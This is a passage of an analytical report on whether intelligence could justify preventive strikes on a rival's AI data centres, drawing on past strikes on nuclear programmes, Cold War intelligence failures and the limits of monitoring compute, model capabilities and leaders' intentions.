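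Chinese media repeated Hartung's phrase, and the Shanghai news site Guancha put it in the headline of its 4 September report. A commentary on 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to go to war. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, attributed the proposal to American anxiety in an interview with Kankan News.

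Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of the state-owned Global Times, went further and threatened that China would respond to an attack on its data centres by firing missiles at the American mainland, according to 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu does not speak for the government, and it is easy to make threats without carrying them out. But a planner who assumed that China would not retaliate would set *C* much too low.

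There is still a good case for the study Stokes wants. Officials who decide in advance what would count as proof are less likely to lower the standard in a panic, and a serious study might conclude that no obtainable evidence would be enough. Stokes's own report gives reasons for caution. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI research as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. It also warns that AGI may not arrive as a distinct event that outsiders could observe, in which case there might be no clear moment to strike.

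The report also recommends preparing to steal or copy Chinese AGI, which could make a strike less tempting. If theft reduced the American loss from 1,000 to 100, the threshold in the first example would rise from 4% to 33%. But Stokes concedes that it has been decades since the US government was organised to steal technological secrets, and the agencies that would carry out the theft would also have to supply the proof for a strike.

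American planning for strikes on Chinese data centres could make a mistaken strike more likely. If Beijing expects the United States to look for data centres to bomb, it has a reason to disperse them, bury them or hide what they are for. American spies would then find a smaller share of real programmes, and a search that found nothing would reassure Washington less. In Debs and Monteiro's model, those are the conditions in which a government attacks a programme that does not exist.

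## What intelligence showed before past strikes on weapons programmes

Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons since the 1940s. The table compares five cases in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, a rival's weapons programme. Analysts usually knew more about what the rival was building than about what its leaders intended to do with it.

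| Case | What analysts knew | How confident they were | What leaders decided | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | China was building a bomb | Sure of the programme, unsure of its timing | The United States did not strike | China's first bomb used uranium, not plutonium as expected |
| Iraq, 1981 | France was building Iraq a reactor | Israeli officials disagreed about the danger | Israel bombed the reactor | Iraq had no organised weapons programme, but then started one |
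| Iraq, 2003 | Little that was new since 1998 | High confidence in active weapons programmes | The United States and its allies invaded | Iraq had no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Syria had almost finished a secret reactor | High confidence in the reactor, low in a weapons programme | Israel bombed the reactor after Washington declined to | Inspectors agreed that it was very likely a reactor |
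| Iran, 2025–26 | Iran had uranium enriched close to weapons grade | US agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon | Israel and the United States attacked in both years | Inspectors lost track of the uranium after the first attack |

### China, 1963–64

In January 1963, the White House adviser McGeorge Bundy told the director of the CIA that President John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how seriously American officials then looked for ways to stop China from getting nuclear weapons.

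Nobody in Washington doubted that China was trying to build a bomb, since spy planes and satellites had photographed several of its nuclear sites. But analysts assumed the first bomb would use plutonium, so they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also underestimated the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In July 1963, American officials thought it could hold about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed for weapons-grade uranium. In fact, the plant was months away from producing enough for a bomb.

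That spring, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had listed ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban. These ranged from propaganda to blockades, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon, but the acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called open military force "unrealistic". Soviet help would reduce the risks, so Kennedy had an envoy sound out Nikita Khrushchev in July. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". In September, the son of Taiwan's leader proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down.

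Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined in detail whether to attack China's nuclear facilities in *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964). He warned that the United States might not have found all the targets, that an attack would gain perhaps four or five years before China rebuilt its plants underground, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He did not think the danger justified these risks, because China would know that American nuclear forces could destroy it. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. He also thought Johnson had undervalued the effect of a strike on other countries that were considering the bomb.

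By August 1964, satellite photographs showed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nur in western China. CIA analysts concluded in *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) that this was a test site and could be ready in about two months. They admitted that it would be "incongruous" to finish a test site without a bomb to test. But they thought Baotou was probably China's only source of bomb material and could not supply enough before mid-1965, so they predicted that China would not test a bomb until after the end of 1964. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, thought that nobody would build such a tower unless a test was close. Burr writes in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* that Whiting had also seen a report that China's premier had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October.

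On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test happen rather than attack without provocation. Better intelligence would probably not have changed the decision. *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that day that the exact date of the test did not matter to him, because he knew of no political action he would take if he had it. McCone, the CIA director, had wanted another spy flight. Johnson also had an election in seven weeks and was trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

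China tested its bomb on 16 October, and the debris showed that the bomb used uranium. A raid on the supposed reactor at Baotou that autumn would not have prevented the test, because China had assembled the device in August. Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done "far more harm than good", because China became a cautious nuclear power, as Robert Johnson had predicted.

### Israel's strike on Osirak, 1981

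Israel knew where Iraq's Osirak reactor was and what it looked like, because France was building it openly near Baghdad under international inspection. France had also promised to shut it down if Iraq tried to use it for weapons, according to a USC Dornsife article. It was unclear what Saddam Hussein wanted the reactor for. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* recounts that Israel first tried to delay the project through diplomatic pressure while its air force prepared a raid.

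The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services both opposed bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin overruled them. He expected the reactor to start operating in the summer of 1981, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June, three weeks before an election. Begin, whose parents the Nazis had murdered, said the raid had prevented another Holocaust.

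In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter disputes that the raid was a success. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had been caught trying. For years, many people had considered the raid a success because Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991.

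*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) provides the most detailed evidence, using new Iraqi sources that include interviews with scientists from the programme. It finds that Iraq had no secret nuclear weapons programme before the raid on Osirak, and that the raid caused it to start one. Iraq's scientists had hoped to learn skills at Osirak that they could use later at a reactor without inspectors. After the raid, Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment, which was slower and technically harder. The programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. American investigators reached a similar conclusion in 2004, writing that the loss of the reactor had "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

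The raid may still have delayed an Iraqi bomb. The length of any delay depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. But the raid probably made Saddam more determined to build a bomb, though he might have become so anyway during his war with Iran. Begin could not have learned about this effect from any intelligence on the reactor. The raid also led Iraq to hide its programme. Braut-Hegghammer warns in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that such attacks can give outsiders a false sense of security.

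### The invasion of Iraq, 2003

After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's enrichment programme Western intelligence agencies had missed. Analysts were determined not to underestimate Saddam again and came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that he was hiding things well. When inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, analysts lost the best source of evidence that could have corrected them.

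In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and expanding some of them. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. In 2005, a commission appointed by President George W. Bush reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, and explained how several of the inferences had failed.

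Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Energy Department, who knew more about centrifuges, correctly judged that the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom the CIA had been unable to interview. He had made up the story. Other sources seemed to confirm it, but one was a known fabricator whose reports intelligence agencies had failed to withdraw.

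For chemical weapons, analysts relied heavily on satellite images of tanker trucks at ammunition depots, because they had linked this kind of truck to chemical weapons in the past. They saw the trucks more often in 2002, but the satellites were also photographing the depots more often, which may explain much of the increase. A worried government that pointed more satellites at a rival's data centres could likewise see more activity there even if little had changed.

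Saddam's behaviour seemed to confirm these errors. Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in 1991, but did much of this in secret and kept poor records, so it could not later prove it. Saddam told his FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Iraq had used chemical weapons in its 1980–1988 war with Iran, which killed hundreds of thousands of people, and Iranian doubt about whether Iraq still had them was useful to Saddam. He also feared that inspectors would help his enemies find him.

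Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has banned weapons, and the state then obstructs inspectors. If 90% of guilty states and 10% of innocent ones would obstruct inspectors, the estimate should rise to 90%. But if 80% of innocent states in the same position would do so to deter a neighbour, it should rise only to about 53%. American analysts gave too little thought to why Saddam might act as if he had banned weapons even if he had none.

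When Saddam Hussein finally decided to cooperate with inspectors in late 2002, his efforts to comply looked suspicious too. His officials ordered units to search for traces of old weapons programmes and remove them so that inspectors would find nothing. American intelligence intercepted an officer's order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the UN Security Council in February 2003 as evidence of concealment. Researchers who studied captured Iraqi records for the US military later concluded that the order had been part of the attempt to comply.

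Bad intelligence made the Iraq war easier to justify but probably did not cause the decision to invade. Vice President Cheney said publicly on 26 August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The agencies wrote their estimate more than a month later, and only because senators had asked for one. In July, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service had reported after a visit to Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy", according to the minutes of a meeting in London. The 2005 commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Both accounts could be true, because analysts can make honest mistakes that happen to support a decision the president has already made.

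The inspectors' return to Iraq gave Washington a chance to check the estimate. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators later found that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991, though Saddam had hoped to restore his weapons capability once sanctions ended.

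### Israel's strike on Syria's reactor, 2007

Four years later, American intelligence officials were more careful to separate what they had seen from what they inferred. They explained their evidence on Syria to reporters in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), seven months after Israel bombed the site.

US intelligence agencies learned in 2001 of contacts between Syrian officials and North Koreans from their country's nuclear programme. In 2005 they heard of a joint project in eastern Syria, searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates. Nobody could tell from the outside what it was for. In spring 2007 they obtained dozens of ground-level photographs of the building, inside and out. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images. The interior photographs showed a reactor much like the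 one North Korea used to make plutonium, and the site had no power lines to carry electricity away.

The officials gave President Bush four conclusions, each with its own level of confidence:

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building contained a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
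| The reactor was meant to make fuel for nuclear weapons | Low |

Intelligence officials believed Syria had built the reactor to make plutonium for weapons because they could think of no other reason for it. But they had low confidence in this conclusion, as they had not found a plant to extract the plutonium or any work on a warhead. One official said that low confidence did not mean they were less sure, only that they had less evidence. An analyst could think it 80% likely that the plutonium was for weapons and still have low confidence, because one new document could change the estimate to 30% or 99%. A leader who requires a certain probability of a threat before acting therefore needs to know both the estimate and how easily it could change.

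Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to bomb Syria's reactor. According to his memoir, Bush replied that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". Cheney argued for an American strike, but none of Bush's other senior advisers supported him. Washington preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel considered the reactor a threat to its existence and bombed it on 6 September 2007 without asking American approval. The reactor had no fuel yet but could have started within weeks or months.

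Israel and the United States had largely the same photographs but reached different decisions. Israel feared a Syrian bomb more, and American leaders had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons. Israel kept the risk of retaliation low by not announcing the strike, and Syria did not retaliate. American officials also stayed silent because they feared that publicity would put Syria under pressure to respond.

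After the strike, Syria demolished what was left of the building, buried the site and put up a new structure on top. The White House (2008) said this cover-up had reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Inferring this from concealment was sounder than it had been in Iraq, because there was already strong physical evidence of a reactor. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Nobody has publicly identified the rest of a weapons programme, though IAEA inspectors reported in 2025 finding uranium particles at another site that might be connected.

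### The attacks on Iran, 2025 and 2026

At the Syria briefing, an official also complained that the press had misunderstood the agencies' 2007 estimate on Iran. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs bomb material, a missile or other means of delivery, and a warhead design. Iran had stopped only its secret work on the warhead and continued work on the other two. In 2025, officials and politicians were still arguing over how much that distinction mattered.

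On 25 March 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that her agencies judged Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She said Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

The IAEA reported at the end of May that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. If enriched further, this would be enough for about nine bombs by the IAEA's yardstick. On 12 June, the agency's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations to report nuclear material and cooperate with inspectors. These findings were consistent with Gabbard's statement that Iran's leader had not decided to build a weapon, because they concerned Iran's uranium and its failure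 to account for past activities.

Israel attacked the next day. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could produce a weapon within a year or even a few months, and that it had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into a bomb. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. When a reporter reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he replied, "I don't care what she said", and said Iran had been very close to a bomb. On 22 June, the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow.

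Opportunity explains the timing of Israel's attack on Iran at least as well as new evidence does. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, which made an attack less dangerous. Trump's 60-day deadline for a nuclear deal had also just passed. *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) had said in December that Israel might have the upper hand, but that Osirak was a warning about the risk of miscalculation.

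There was a reasonable argument for attacking without proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb. A state with that much enriched uranium might need only days or weeks to make weapons-grade material, and spies might not learn of the order in time. But this argument depends on what Iran could do rather than what it had decided, so it could have justified an attack at any time in the previous few years.

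American officials disagreed about how far the June attacks had set back Iran's nuclear programme. An early military intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, the CIA director said Iran would need years to rebuild several sites, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The attacks damaged Iran's ability to make more enriched uranium, but inspectors also lost access to the bombed sites and could no longer verify where the existing material was. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the attacks began.

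On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating. Trump said the aim was to remove "imminent threats" and cited Iran's nuclear work and missiles. On 2 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that Washington struck first because it knew Israel was going to attack and expected Iran to respond by attacking American forces. This is an argument for preemption, but the expected Iranian attack would have been a response to an ally's preventive war.

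Gabbard's written testimony to the Senate on 18 March further weakened the nuclear argument. She wrote that the 2025 attacks had destroyed Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it since, but she left this passage out when she spoke. The unverified uranium was still a danger, but it had been since the previous June. Much of the intelligence is still secret, so any judgement about 2026 is provisional.

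Braut-Hegghammer suggested in 2011 that attacks are most likely to backfire against countries, such as Iran, that can already make their own bomb material but have not agreed to build a bomb. The 2026 attack killed Khamenei on its first day. American analysts had spent two decades watching for his decision, and whatever they knew about his reluctance to build a bomb was of little use in predicting what his successors would do.

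### Whether fear lowered the standard of proof

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines all the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked or seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to do so when they felt highly threatened. The signs of such a threat were past violent conflict between the two countries, a very autocratic government in the target state and opposed foreign policy interests. They also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

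We would expect this association if fear lowers the standard of proof, since a government that expects a larger loss should accept weaker evidence. But we would also expect it if enemies have other reasons to attack each other. Past wars, for example, might make a government more afraid of a rival's reactor, or more eager for an excuse to weaken that rival. A statistical association cannot distinguish between these explanations. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reproduced one of the main results of Fuhrmann and Kreps from the original data and code, but this confirms only that the calculation was correct.

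The number of past attacks on nuclear programmes depends on what one counts. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials were targeted. Braut-Hegghammer counted only three discriminate attacks up to 2011: Osirak, the Syrian reactor and the Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway. That count excludes the bombing of nuclear sites during the Iran–Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War. Horschig's study of preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023 describes an overall increase.

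Fuhrmann and Kreps studied targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and none of the four target countries in the cases above had them when a rival attacked or considered attacking. The finding about retaliation is therefore weak evidence on whether Chinese or American nuclear weapons would deter an attack on either country's data centres. Even in 1964, before China had a bomb, its ability to retaliate against American allies and bases was one reason not to attack it.

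Another test of whether evidence mattered is whether different evidence would have changed the decision. In 1964 Rusk said it would make no difference to him, and in 2003 Bush invaded despite what the inspectors had reported. Trump dismissed his own agencies' assessment in 2025. Of the five cases, a standard of proof most clearly held a leader back in Syria, where it restrained Bush, but Israel destroyed the reactor anyway.

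Fear probably lowered the standard of proof for Israel's strikes in 1981 and 2007. It also mattered in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because the attacks of September 2001 had made American leaders much less willing to live with uncertainty. But in Iraq and Iran, leaders also wanted to remove or weaken a hostile government and believed they could do so without unacceptable losses. A better intelligence estimate might not have prevented either war, but it would have made the case for war harder to present to allies and legislators. That is a weaker restraint than a proof threshold, but still a useful one.

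Deadlines may be the most relevant part of this record for AI. Israel bombed both reactors shortly before they could start, because waiting would have made an attack more harmful or less useful. A government that feared a rival's AI model would feel similar pressure to attack before training finished, since the rival could then copy the model to other sites. It would have to act on evidence about buildings and chips, while the model's abilities were still uncertain and perhaps before the rival's leaders had decided how to use it.

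## What outsiders can see of a rival's AI programme

A government that fears a rival's AI programme wants to know how much compute the rival has, what its systems can do and what its leaders intend. Compute is the easiest of these to observe, and intentions are the hardest. Capabilities matter most in determining whether the rival gains a decisive advantage, but outsiders mostly have to infer them from compute, and that inference is getting less reliable.

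Arms control treaties refer to "national technical means", which are ways of monitoring a rival without its consent, such as satellites and intercepted signals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly for AI, to include energy data, customs records, financial transactions and insiders who report violations. It does not include inspections, which need the rival's permission.

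### Chips, buildings and power

Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips need enormous cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how researchers estimate a site's capacity from satellite images, building permits and hardware specifications. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic draws just over 1,000 megawatts, and one in Memphis has the computing power of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese analysts can read American permits and company filings, but American analysts get much less of this material from China and have to rely more on satellite images.

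Satellite images reliably reveal data centres down to about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A cluster of 100 H100s is far smaller and fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air conditioning.

Heat can show whether a large site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from orbit, published one showing activity at a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centres from others.

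To avoid detection, a state could also build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Underground construction still leaves traces. Defense One (2021) reported that when Iran was building a uranium plant inside a mountain at Natanz, analysts tracked the construction workers outside and estimated that the plant was 18 to 24 months from completion. Secret work inside an existing military facility would leave fewer such traces.

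Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling use about as much power as 20 American households. The chips use it day and night, while most businesses use far less when closed. A utility in British Columbia compared the power entering and leaving parts of its grid to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

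A foreign government would have to steal a rival's electricity grid data, and a state with a secret project could falsify it. Even accurate data might not reveal a training run. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^27 operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts. About fifty American industrial sites, including refineries and steel mills, use enough power to hide that load in their meter readings.

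Sales records help outsiders estimate the most chips a rival could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips is still enough for a very large secret project. Customs records also miss chips that a country makes for itself, and buyers can hide behind shell companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblowers could still reveal a programme spread over many small sites, so insiders may be the best source on one.

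### What the systems can do

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If a system takes 100 megawatts to train today and the requirement falls threefold a year, a rival could train an equally capable system in the same time with about 11 megawatts two years from now. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the rival would need only one megawatt, far below what satellites can reliably find. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the annual improvement at 16 to 60 times, which would reduce the requirement to less than 10 megawatts within the first year.

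In small-scale experiments, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A rival could get either improvement by copying files, without changing anything visible in satellite images.

Outsiders can test a model that a company has released, but they need human sources or stolen data to assess one it keeps internal. More than two dozen sources told Axios that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). If the companies did so, China would lose its easiest way to measure American progress.

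Outsiders can sometimes learn about an unreleased model from its results. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, every government learned something about what the company had. But a military laboratory that found a better way to track submarines would not publish it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes another model that Anthropic used heavily but did not plan to release. The public knows about Model 2 only because Anthropic disclosed it.

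In November, OpenAI also published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Its chief scientist acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* analysed the 13 models in the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a spy's six-month-old report could miss as much progress as the old rate produced in three and a half years.

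The cause of the acceleration is less clear. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and extra compute at once. If so, the fast rate may not last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

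Models can also become much more capable with little change in pretraining loss. Mowshowitz points out that this happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Much of that progress came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn by trial and error. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A spy who had stolen only the loss figures would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress.

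Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, but Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data. They would probably stop sharing it if their governments came to treat it as a military secret. Rivals would then rely mainly on espionage, and American laboratories may be easy targets. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that this vulnerability could doom an American superintelligence project from the start. Beijing may therefore know more about America's internal models than the American public does.

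### What the leaders intend

Ownership records are weak evidence of intentions. Strider, a private intelligence company, found that 88 of 856 entities involved in building China's AI data centres had ties to the Chinese military, its defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. It took this as a sign that the data centres were meant for military use from the beginning. But about 90% of the entities had no documented tie, and the same test would make American data centres look military too, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all have Pentagon contracts.

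404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. Intercepted conversations or a source close to the leadership could reveal more, but not a decision the leaders had not yet made.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, which was far too high. They had little evidence of missiles on launch pads, so they relied heavily on estimates of how many Soviet factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned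 on the "missile gap" in 1960.

U-2 spy planes had found few missile launch sites in the Soviet Union, but they had photographed only part of the country, and the flights over it ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. American satellites began returning film that August. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after getting better photographs of the likely sites, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four, while the United States had dozens.

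American analysts had judged what missiles the Soviet Union would build by what it could build. Khrushchev had decided not to deploy many of the first missiles, which were large and took hours to prepare for launch. American officials could repeat this error if they assumed that China was using all its chips for one secret project. A member of the congressional commission on China said he assumed that the country's best AI was "behind the curtain" and that "we should assume that at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025). This assumption may be prudent when planning defences, but it would be a poor basis for a strike because no search could disprove it.

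Estimates can also be too low. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the gap between the United States and China proved far narrower than many had expected. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends separating the people who assess a rival's progress from those who build AI, because the builders could exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. This would address the kind of conflict of interest that the Air Force had. Even then, a dispute about AI would be harder to settle than the one about missiles. Satellites could count launchers because they are large, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the model inside can do.

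### RYAN and Able Archer

In 1981, the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, launched a programme to detect an attack before it happened. It was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers in Western capitals watched for signs such as blood donation drives and lights on late at night in defence ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow could then take the reports as confirmation.

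The KGB used a computer model that rated Soviet power as a percentage of American power. According to a 1990 review for the US president, the score had fallen to 45 by 1984, and anything below 40 counted as dangerous inferiority. A government that tracked an AI race through a single index could likewise become alarmed by its own calculations.

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

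Historians disagree about how close NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer came to causing a war. A 1990 review, which the US government declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, who collected many of the declassified documents, also considers the danger real. But American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that there was no war scare over Able Archer and that RYAN, the Soviet programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, was still too undeveloped to have caused one. There is strong evidence that the Soviet military took precautions, but little that Soviet leaders were about to order a strike.

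The signs RYAN tracked were poor evidence of war planning because they had many innocent causes. Lights on late in a government office could mean officials were planning a war or finishing a budget. Human sources on both sides gave better information. Gordievsky told Britain how frightened Moscow seemed, and Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing to attack.

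### Testing the warning signs

A useful warning sign of a decisive AI advance would have to appear early enough for a government to respond, and much more often before a real advance than at other times. If such advances are rare, even a sign that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a government suspects 1,000 projects of seeking a decisive advantage, and 5% of them really are. An indicator that flags 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others would flag 45 real projects and 95 others, so only 32% of its alarms would be correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase that share to only 34%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 1% instead would increase it to 83%.

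Nobody knows any of these rates for AI, because no state has yet made a decisive advance. The table lists six possible signs, with reasons to expect both errors.

| Possible sign | Innocent explanation | How a real advance could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| A huge new data centre | Companies need it for customers | Better algorithms need less compute |
| A surge in chip imports | Firms are stockpiling before new export controls | The chips are smuggled or made at home |
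| Top researchers drop out of sight | They have joined a start-up | The team already works in secret |
| A sudden fall in pretraining loss | Delayed improvements arrive together | The gains come from reinforcement learning |
| A company withholds its best model | It is worried about safety | It never reveals that the model exists |
| Large numbers of new interceptors or submarine sensors | The state is replacing old defences | The attack would rely on software |

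*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests watching for AI researchers whose behaviour changes as if they had joined a secret project. A similar sign worked in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Such changes are weaker evidence now because AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

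Combining signs would help if their errors were independent. In the example, 81% of the projects flagged by two equally good, independent indicators would be real. But an ordinary investment boom could produce new data centres, chip imports and hiring together, so seeing all three might be little more informative than seeing one.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to use indicators for continuing assessment, not as triggers for a set response. The alarm in the example is right a third of the time, which justifies a closer look, but a government that bombed every flagged project would hit the wrong target two times out of three. Officials can still decide in advance what intelligence they would need before a strike, as Stokes recommends, without making the strike automatic.

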